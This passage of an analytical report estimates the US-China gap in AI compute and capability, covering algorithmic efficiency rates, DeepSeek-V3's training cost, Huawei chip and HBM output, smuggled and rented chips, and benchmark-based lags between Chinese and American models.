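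Part of the measured annual rate may therefore come from larger training budgets rather than new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token, trained on budgets that grow 4.1x a year. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at 2x when measured against an ordinary transformer.

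This weakens the absolute claim for a company with few chips. In the example at the start, the restricted developer had a fixed amount of compute and still became 3x as efficient each year. If some of that 3x depends on growing compute budgets, the developer would take longer to reach any given capability. The figures of 63% and 4.1x imply that the efficiency gain over LSTMs is about 2.2x smaller for a developer with a tenth of the compute.

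Both companies train transformers, so the compute gap between them is still tenfold, not 22-fold, when measured with the methods they use. Large Chinese developers also train with a lot of compute. DeepSeek used more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured large developers over small ones, which seems right for a university laboratory but is less relevant to a company with thousands of chips. Their experiments used compute budgets several orders of magnitude smaller than those they extrapolate to, and they did not test improvements in training data.

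Better data may matter more than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of seven model recipes and seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the newest data was equivalent to using 12.0x as much compute, compared with 3.7x for the newest recipe. Changing both together gave an efficiency gain of 1.57x a year, about half the usual baseline. They warn that careful filtering may help small models most, because large models can also learn from lower-quality text. Recipes may also have contributed more than these results suggest, by making very large runs possible.

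| Estimate | Result held fixed | Annual factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7x | Not given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Accuracy in predicting text | About 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of tasks completed | 3x | 2x to 40x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Scher, catch-up | Capability already reached | 16x median, 20x guess | 2x to 200x |
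| Gundlach and colleagues | Accuracy in predicting text, by experiment | 2.1x | Not given |
| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, small models | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x |

The experiments give lower rates than the estimates from released models, partly because they omit distillation, synthetic data and post-training. A rate of 3x is a defensible baseline for pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text. It has probably been too low for training as a whole since reasoning models appeared, but nobody has the data to say by how much.

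### How much developers differ

All of these rates describe the field. The relative claim needs the difference between two developers at the same date, and Mertens and colleagues provide one of the few estimates. Their regression is

logit(score) = β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

where the score is on MMLU-Pro. The coefficient β is 0.789, so a developer effect of 0.789 is worth as much as ten times the compute. The table converts the published effects into compute factors relative to small developers. The ranges are rough 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors, with β held fixed.

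| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Compute factor | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3x | 0.6x to 8x |
| Alibaba's Qwen (China) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7x | 2x to 22x |
| 01.AI (China) | 1.071 (0.159) | 23x | 9x to 57x |
| Meta (US) | 0.535 (0.278) | 5x | 1x to 23x |
| Google (US) | 0.627 (0.198) | 6x | 2x to 19x |
| Anthropic (US) | 0.740 (0.663) | 9x | 0.2x to 380x |
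| OpenAI (US) | 0.805 (0.692) | 10x | 0.2x to 550x |
| Microsoft (US) | 1.407 (0.086) | 61x | 37x to 99x |

DeepSeek has the lowest efficiency factor of the ten main developers in the study, and OpenAI's is 4.6x as high. If these estimates were accurate, efficiency would widen the compute gap between them instead of offsetting it. But the range for OpenAI runs from far less efficient than a small developer to hundreds of times more efficient. The ranges are probably too narrow, because the standard errors are clustered by developer, which tends to understate the uncertainty of an effect estimated from a single developer.

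The comparison also depends on which models are included. Among the main developers' larger models, OpenAI is 4.2x as efficient as DeepSeek and 24x as efficient as Qwen. When these developers' smaller models are included, the figures fall to 1.9x and 0.8x, which puts Qwen slightly ahead of OpenAI. These results show no consistent American or Chinese advantage.

A developer effect also reflects training data and the use of stronger models as teachers, not just better algorithms. Microsoft's high factor may partly reflect its Phi models, a well-known example of training on synthetic data. Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same company. After adjusting for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is 41x as efficient as one at the 10th, so one impressive model is weak evidence about its developer.

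The same study attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of the period, more compute added 2.9 to the logit of the score. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the developers added 0.3. GPT-4.5's model effect was less favourable than Llama 2's, and this reduced the logit by 1.3.

The figure for GPT-4.5 is doubtful because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's compute, and the researchers relied on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a cluster of 100,000 would need more than three years for such a run, so the true figure is almost certainly much lower. With a tenth of the compute and the same coefficients, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 but would still be the largest. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute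 dominated when they left out every model with an estimate from this source. Their data exclude reasoning models, though, so the conclusion may not hold for current frontier models.

### The compute needed to find better methods

A restricted developer can easily adopt methods that others publish. To become more efficient than its rivals, it needs methods that they don't have, and finding those takes experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it adds up the compute used for the experiments in the original paper and lists the speed of the hardware.

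Many innovations took surprisingly little computation to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and developing them doesn't require training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a large training run across chips, was tested on hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

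Barnett then estimated that limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out about half of the innovations. Limiting the hardware to eight H100s would also have ruled out about half. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

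However, the published experiments leave out most of the search, because papers seldom report the ideas that researchers abandoned. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute a central step of the transformer, took 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a little over two days on eight H100s. If a team had to try 50 ideas of that size to find one that worked, it would need almost four months on the same hardware. Barnett acknowledges that his totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, because they could have used less.

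Failed experiments alone probably don't overturn Barnett's conclusion for a company with thousands of chips. The need to test at full scale is a more serious problem. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good in small tests but not in large ones. Small tests can also understate a method's value, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest at small scale. A developer that can run only small tests will adopt some methods that don't scale and reject some that do. Several of the papers Barnett collected did not include large-scale tests, and his data omit everything that closed developers keep secret.

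Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, total compute grew 2.5x a year and hardware speed grew 2.1x. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s running for about a month, not counting failures. The evidence supports Barnett's view of the past decade's innovations, but it gives less reason to think a widening compute gap will leave future research unaffected.

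### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and put its training cost at $5.576 million in its technical report. It calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers the final training run, an extension to longer texts and post-training. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes staff costs and the later work that produced R1.

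The amount of compute DeepSeek reported for training V3 is plausible. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that in the reported hours, each chip would have had to run at about a third of its peak 16-bit speed.

The $5.6 million covers only the final training run of V3, so it is not comparable with another company's whole research budget. RAND notes that DeepSeek also had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, bought before the controls. At about a third of its peak speed, that cluster could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, around ten times what the V3 run required. There is no public figure for how much of it DeepSeek used for experiments. If experiments took four times as much compute as the final run, the two together would cost about $28 million at the same rental rate.

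Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay that V3 followed the existing trend. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, nine to twelve months before V3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes his guess for the rate of progress as "maybe ~4x/year". At that rate, an equivalent model would be 3x to 4x cheaper to train by the time of V3. He also judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, with the gap equivalent to a factor of two in compute, so a cost up to 8x lower would fit the trend. If Sonnet cost $40 million to train, an 8x reduction would bring the cost to $5 million.

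In a RAND commentary, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim likewise described DeepSeek's gains as part of a predictable trend, and said the same process had produced small American models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Amodei's version of this argument is hard to check, because Anthropic has not published Sonnet's exact cost and the factor of two is his own judgement. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and favours strict controls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that training-efficiency rates like his are misleading.

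Whether V3 beat the trend of 3x a year depends on the model it is compared with. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3 used about a sixth of that, a fall of 2.8x a year, although it was also the better model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out only five months before V3 and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 11x as much as V3, yet V3 matched or beat it on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. Over five months, the trend would account for a saving of only 1.6x.

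V3 was therefore far more efficient than the leading American open-weight model of its day, but not clearly more efficient than the best closed models, whose compute is secret. Being "on trend" is also a weak test because the trend is so uncertain. At 2x a year, 21 months would cut the compute needed by 3.4x, and at 50x a year by more than 900x. The low factor for DeepSeek in Mertens and colleagues' regression doesn't settle whether V3 was ahead of the trend, since it averages over the company's models and V3 may have been much better than the others.

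## How much computing power the controls take away

The chip shortfall that efficiency must offset can be defined as the ratio of American to Chinese compute, or as the ratio of the compute Chinese developers would have had without the controls to the compute they actually have. Only the second ratio measures what the controls take away, because Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones anyway.

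Suppose American companies have 10 units of compute and Chinese companies have 1. If the Chinese companies would have bought 4 units on an open market, the controls cut their compute by a factor of 4. If they would have bought only 1.25 units, the controls cut it by a factor of 1.25, and the rest of the tenfold gap comes from having less money or less demand. On a log scale, algorithms twice as efficient as the Americans' would offset 30% of the tenfold gap in either case, but they would offset half of the fourfold restriction and more than cancel the smaller one.

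Spending gives a rough idea of how large the gap would be without the controls. Goldman Sachs projected that five American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026 and four large Chinese companies about $102 billion (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). At equal prices, the American companies would get about 7.5 times as much new hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they also have less income to spend. But the controls affect budgets too, since a company that can't buy the chips it wants has less reason to build data centres.

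### Converting chips to a common unit

Analysts usually convert chips to H100-equivalents before adding them up. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100. Analysts can convert official statistics in a similar way. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites conference data that put China's capacity in June 2025 at 788 × 10¹⁸ operations a second with 16-bit arithmetic. That equals about 800,000 H100s.

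This unit measures arithmetic, which matters most for training. Inference often depends on memory bandwidth, where Huawei is less far behind. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations a second as Huawei's 950DT but has only twice the memory bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes the B300 also costs twice as much, in which case the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar.

Comparing countries by electricity use would overstate the computing power of the one with less efficient chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. That is about 2,100 watts for each H100-equivalent, three times what an H100 chip draws, although some of the difference comes from networking and the rest of the server.

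The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the past year's sales make up 60% of all computing power ever sold. A country that bought no chips for a year would keep its existing stock, but its share of the world's computing power would fall by 60%.

### What China can make

Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the estimated totals are 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of the study's confidence intervals.

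The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Epoch AI modelled Huawei's output from the memory it could get:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
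| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American restrictions took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 200 times less compute than Nvidia in 2026 and 100 times less in 2028. The gap in memory bandwidth would be 71x in 2026 and 32x in 2028. These figures exclude Huawei's 950PR chip, which needs no HBM. Including it would raise Huawei's output without foreign memory to about 2% of Nvidia's in 2026.

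Low yields make the memory shortage worse, because much of what a factory produces doesn't work. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing HBM3, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times. Raising that share to three-fifths would triple CXMT's usable output without any new machines.

A larger die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) is more likely to contain a defect, so yield falls as die size grows. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137 mm² phone processors work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. By the same formula, shrinking a die from 665 to 400 mm² raises the yield from 18% to 35%. Huawei made roughly this change between the 910C and the 950, probably to improve yield. The 70% is an assumption, so these numbers illustrate the effect and don't measure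 yields at SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer.

Estimates of Huawei's production also differ. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Epoch AI puts the figure at 800,000. If Lutnick meant only chips with Chinese-made processors, that may explain some of the difference. Huawei obtained about 3 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a proxy company. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, estimates that their computing power equals that of about a million H100s. Counting both these dies and the finished chips that contain them would count the same compute twice.

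China's dependence on imports could fall without its supply catching up. The Hindustan Times cites a forecast by the bank UBS that Chinese companies will supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. A collapse in imports would raise that share even if Chinese production stayed flat. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China's HBM production capacity grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

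The ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's does not measure the gap in computing power between China and the United States, because Nvidia sells to customers around the world, Google and others also make AI chips, and Chinese developers use many Nvidia chips.

### Smuggled, stockpiled and rented chips

The most complete recent estimate of China's supply comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It puts the 2026 total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, as ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports, including Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies use remotely. According to the Hindustan Times, remote access supplies nearly a quarter of the total and smuggling another fifth. Those shares are about 1 million and 0.9 million H100-equivalents.

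Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first adds up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each handles. The median estimates are 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. The combined estimate is 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

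The interval is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling. Two cases also make up almost 90% of the alleged total: Supermicro servers that the company's employees allegedly diverted, and chips reportedly missing from the Singaporean company Megaspeed's data centres.

Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference of roughly $3 billion would be enough to buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents. This discrepancy supports the view that smuggling was large, although trade records can disagree for other reasons.

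An earlier model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 169,000. Epoch AI based part of its method on the earlier model, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

Many comparisons leave out rented chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but most leading developers don't own the ones they use. The dataset's Chinese total also excludes smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Both omissions make the gap in computing power look larger than it is.

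King (2026) argues in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's compute by more than 60%. Rented chips would then make up about 38% of China's total. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the share at more than a third in April 2026 and about a fifth in November. The later estimate comes from a new model, so the change doesn't mean Chinese companies rented less.

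The Institute for Progress expected China's supply to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, including 2.8 million through remote access. It was still calling for tighter limits on foreign cloud services at the time, so the forecast predates the American rule of November 2026. If the rule ended all remote access and Chinese companies found no replacement, the forecast would fall by about a third, to 6 million.

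Stockpiles may reduce the effect of the controls for a while. The Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably hold large reserves of advanced Nvidia chips, and that many H200s are said to be in Hong Kong. China has effectively blocked H200 imports, so the chips in Hong Kong add nothing to its usable compute until the government lets them in.

### From a national stock to one training run

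The size of the model a developer can train depends on both its country's total compute and the share of it that the developer can use. The ratio between the largest American and Chinese training runs is therefore the ratio of the two countries' total compute, multiplied by the American developer's share and divided by the Chinese developer's share. If the US had 8 times as much compute as China, an American developer using 5% of its country's compute would have only twice as much for its run as a Chinese developer using 20%.

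Heim compares chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many products or serve as large a market. The controls therefore affect an entire AI industry more than they affect any single training run.

A developer can't easily combine a fifth of China's compute, because the chips differ in type and location. The Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds less than 2% of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, the Huawei site could still perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 75 times what DeepSeek used to train V3.

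That calculation assumes Huawei's chips work as well in large groups as Nvidia's, which is doubtful. Epoch AI's totals imply that an Ascend 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100 on paper, while DeepSeek researchers put its performance at 60% of an H100's, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but failed to complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. This obstacle may be shrinking, since Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that the food-delivery company Meituan has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators.

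Rented chips matter more for the largest training runs than their share of the national total suggests, because overseas clusters are much larger than domestic ones. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese developers trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese developers can only rent or smuggle.

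AI Frontiers cites media reports from 2025 that up to 80% of China's chips were unused, partly because state-owned companies had managed their data centres badly. If that figure is even roughly right, a shortage of good clusters limited Chinese developers more than the number of chips in the country did.

### What Chinese companies would have bought

Chinese customers spent almost $18 billion on Nvidia's H20 before the United States stopped sales in April 2025. Epoch AI converts these purchases to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $82,000 each. For six of the smuggling cases it collected, it also gives the restricted chips' price before the smugglers' markup, about $15,000 to $37,500 per H100-equivalent. Four of the six prices fall between about $18,000 and $25,000, at which the same money would have bought 720,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents. The controls therefore took away 70%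 to 80% of the arithmetic capacity the money could have bought. The loss for inference was smaller because the H20 has fast memory.

Chips other than the H20 make up most of China's stock, so the effect on the total was smaller. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which it had made or legally imported 1.2 million and smuggled the rest. If China had spent the H20 money on unrestricted chips instead, the total would have been 2.4 to 2.7 million, or 1.3 to 1.4 times the actual figure.

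That calculation holds spending fixed, but Chinese companies would probably have spent more if each dollar had bought more compute. They would also have avoided the smugglers' markup, which can double the price. If they had ended up with twice as much compute as the calculation assumes, the controls would have reduced their compute by a factor of nearly 3. A range of 1.3x to 3x seems reasonable for the end of 2025, but the upper end relies on a guess about how much the companies would have spent without the controls.

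The price handicap depends heavily on which chips the United States allows. The Institute for Progress estimated that a training cluster of B30As, a Blackwell chip Nvidia proposed for China, would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the fastest controlled chip with the fastest uncontrolled one and found that recent policy changes could reduce the gap from 23.6x to 3.54x. These figures compare individual chips and do not account for how many China would buy.

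Adamson, Khan and colleagues warn in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that more sales to China would also leave fewer chips for American companies if demand exceeded what manufacturers could produce. The controls may therefore widen the gap by increasing America's supply as well as reducing China's.

The loss of computing power looks much larger when the comparison is with a world that also has no limits on chipmaking equipment. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC could have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips if it had been able to buy the most advanced lithography machines from 2019. This is plausible, but it depends on guesses about years of investment, yields and competitors' reactions.

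The Chinese government's decisions account for part of the recent shortfall. It restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed sales again, and then effectively blocked the H200. Attributing the whole shortfall to American controls would therefore overstate their effect.

### The size of the gap

The published figures for the gap between America and China measure different things:

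| Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that ended up in each country, from customs and production data (Epoch AI) | 2022 to 2026 | About 7x |
| Colossus 2 and Huawei's Inner Mongolia site (Epoch AI) | November 2026 | About 14x |
| Compute for training AI (Institute for Progress, reported by ServerNews) | 2026 | About 16x |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's yearly output (Epoch AI) | 2026 | About 26x |

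80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives 16x as the ratio of America's total AI computing power to China's. This is almost certainly a mistake. If China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, America would need 74 million to have 16 times as much. Epoch AI's figures imply the whole world had about 22 million at the end of 2025, and Nvidia was due to add 23 million in 2026.

The stock of chips at the end of 2025 is easier to estimate. If 72% of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents were in the US, as Epoch AI's customs data suggest, the US had about 16 million and China had 1.9 million, a gap of roughly 8x. Uncertainty about smuggling alone puts the gap anywhere from 6x to 11x. If rented chips raised China's compute by 60%, the central estimate would fall to about 5x.

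A fair range for the gap in total usable compute between the two sides at the end of 2025 is therefore 5x to 11x. For the compute available to train the largest models, 14x to 16x in 2026 is a better guide, though that range comes from one comparison of sites and one estimate whose method is known only from press reports.

The largest source of error is remote access, followed by smuggling. ChinaTalk's April analysis, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimates the total only to within an order of magnitude. Counts of known data centres tend to miss Chinese compute, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds. Counts can also overstate China's usable compute, because some chips sit idle and Huawei's software is weaker. The November 2026 rule could widen the gap within months, but ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce it.

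## How far followers trail leaders

If a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back, the effect should eventually show in their models. The usual measure is how many months those models lag behind American ones. For Chinese models released in mid-2026, estimates of the lag range from about six weeks to a year. Much of that range comes from differences in the tests used and in the rules for deciding when a Chinese model has caught up.

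### Lag in time and gap in score

The lag is the time since the leader first reached the score of the follower's best model today. The gap in score is the difference between the scores of the two developers' best models on the same day. When the leader progresses steadily, the gap equals its rate of progress multiplied by the lag.

That rate has changed. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. Suppose a leader improves by 6 points a year for two years and then by 14 points a year for two more:

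| End of year | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in score | When the leader had the follower's score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 | 106 | 6 points | End of year 1 | 12 months |
| 4 | 140 | 133 | 7 points | Middle of year 4 | 6 months |

The lag has halved, even though the gap in score has grown. In the last two years, the follower gained 27 points and the leader gained 28. The lag fell only because the leader now gains the same number of points in less time.

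Epoch AI estimates that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. A follower that stayed exactly seven months behind throughout would therefore have ended up almost twice as far behind in score.

### The average lag between China and the United States

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and looks for the last date when the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

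At the end of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the best Chinese score, 145.3. The best American score had last been within a point of that in April 2025, just before OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.8. Chinese models therefore lagged by about eight and a half months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0, which put Qwen3-Max 8.7 points behind.

The lag averaged seven months over the whole period and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. An American model held the top score throughout.

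The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. If Chinese developers release a leading model every four months, and each is five months behind at release, the lag ranges from five to nine months and averages seven. Most commentators estimate the lag just after a new model appears, so their figures tend to be lower than the average over time.

### Open-weight and closed models

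Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points.

The four-month figure uses a looser rule for a match than the seven-month figure, so the two don't mean that the Chinese lag fell. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open-weight model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months. The 8-point gap in score also suggests a lag longer than four months, since the frontier gains 14 points a year and so takes almost seven months to gain 8.

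Under the looser rule, a model's lag can look shorter when its score is less certain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The top of that range almost equals the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out the same week. More test results could narrow the interval and lengthen the measured lag, even if neither model changed.

"Open-weight" and "Chinese" are also different categories, since Meta and OpenAI have released open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. The lags for open-weight and Chinese models are now similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. At the end of 2025, Alibaba's best open-weight model scored within 0.1 points of its closed Qwen3-Max. But a lag measured for open-weight models in 2023 or 2024 may partly reflect American models.

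### Tests of cybersecurity skills

Governments have paid particular attention to hacking, where a short lag leaves defenders little time to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. One simulation is the 32-step attack on which evaluators later tested Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that this attack would take a human expert about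 20 hours.

AISI considers the network simulations weaker evidence because there are few of them. They also cannot show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. But a real attacker needs both hacking skill and the ability to follow a long plan, so the seven-month figure may be more relevant to actual attacks. AISI did not tune the models for its tests, and it notes that its results may therefore slightly understate what open-weight models can do.

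The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. This large gap is compatible with a lag of only four months on some tasks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded, and GLM-5.2 had caught up with the level just before those jumps. The four-month lag therefore does not measure how far the leaders had since moved ahead.

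Epoch AI also has a version of its index for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is the best open-weight model on it and scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. This estimate applies only to cybersecurity and depends on which older closed models GLM-5.3 has matched. A newer model such as Claude Opus 5.5 could be slightly or vastly better without changing it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* therefore misdescribes the estimate as a six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5.

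### How the choice of test changes the lag

Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to carry out tasks independently, and that none tested cybersecurity or long documents.

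A follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier leading models. Counting from the release of the better one gives a low estimate of the lag, and counting from the weaker one gives a high estimate. On the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used collection of benchmarks, this method puts Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Its preliminary ECI score of 155.5, calculated by scaling01, puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was released seven months earlier.

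The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short programming problems, areas where Chinese developers do well. The ECI comes from a statistical model much like Zhu's, so it depends less on weights someone chose. It is the better guide to general capability, but the Artificial Analysis index may be more useful to a company that mainly wants a programming assistant.

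The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. He suspects that Chinese developers "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. The article also reports that a US government study published in May 2026 found a similar gap.

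GLM-5.2, released after his analysis, shows how uneven the pattern is. It was about four months behind on the public Artificial Analysis index. On two private tests, it was seven months behind on unusual machine-learning tasks and a year behind on trick questions that require common sense. Yet it beat GPT-5.5, then two months old, on a new test of office work that Z.ai could not have trained it for. Tuning to public benchmarks therefore explains only some of the results.

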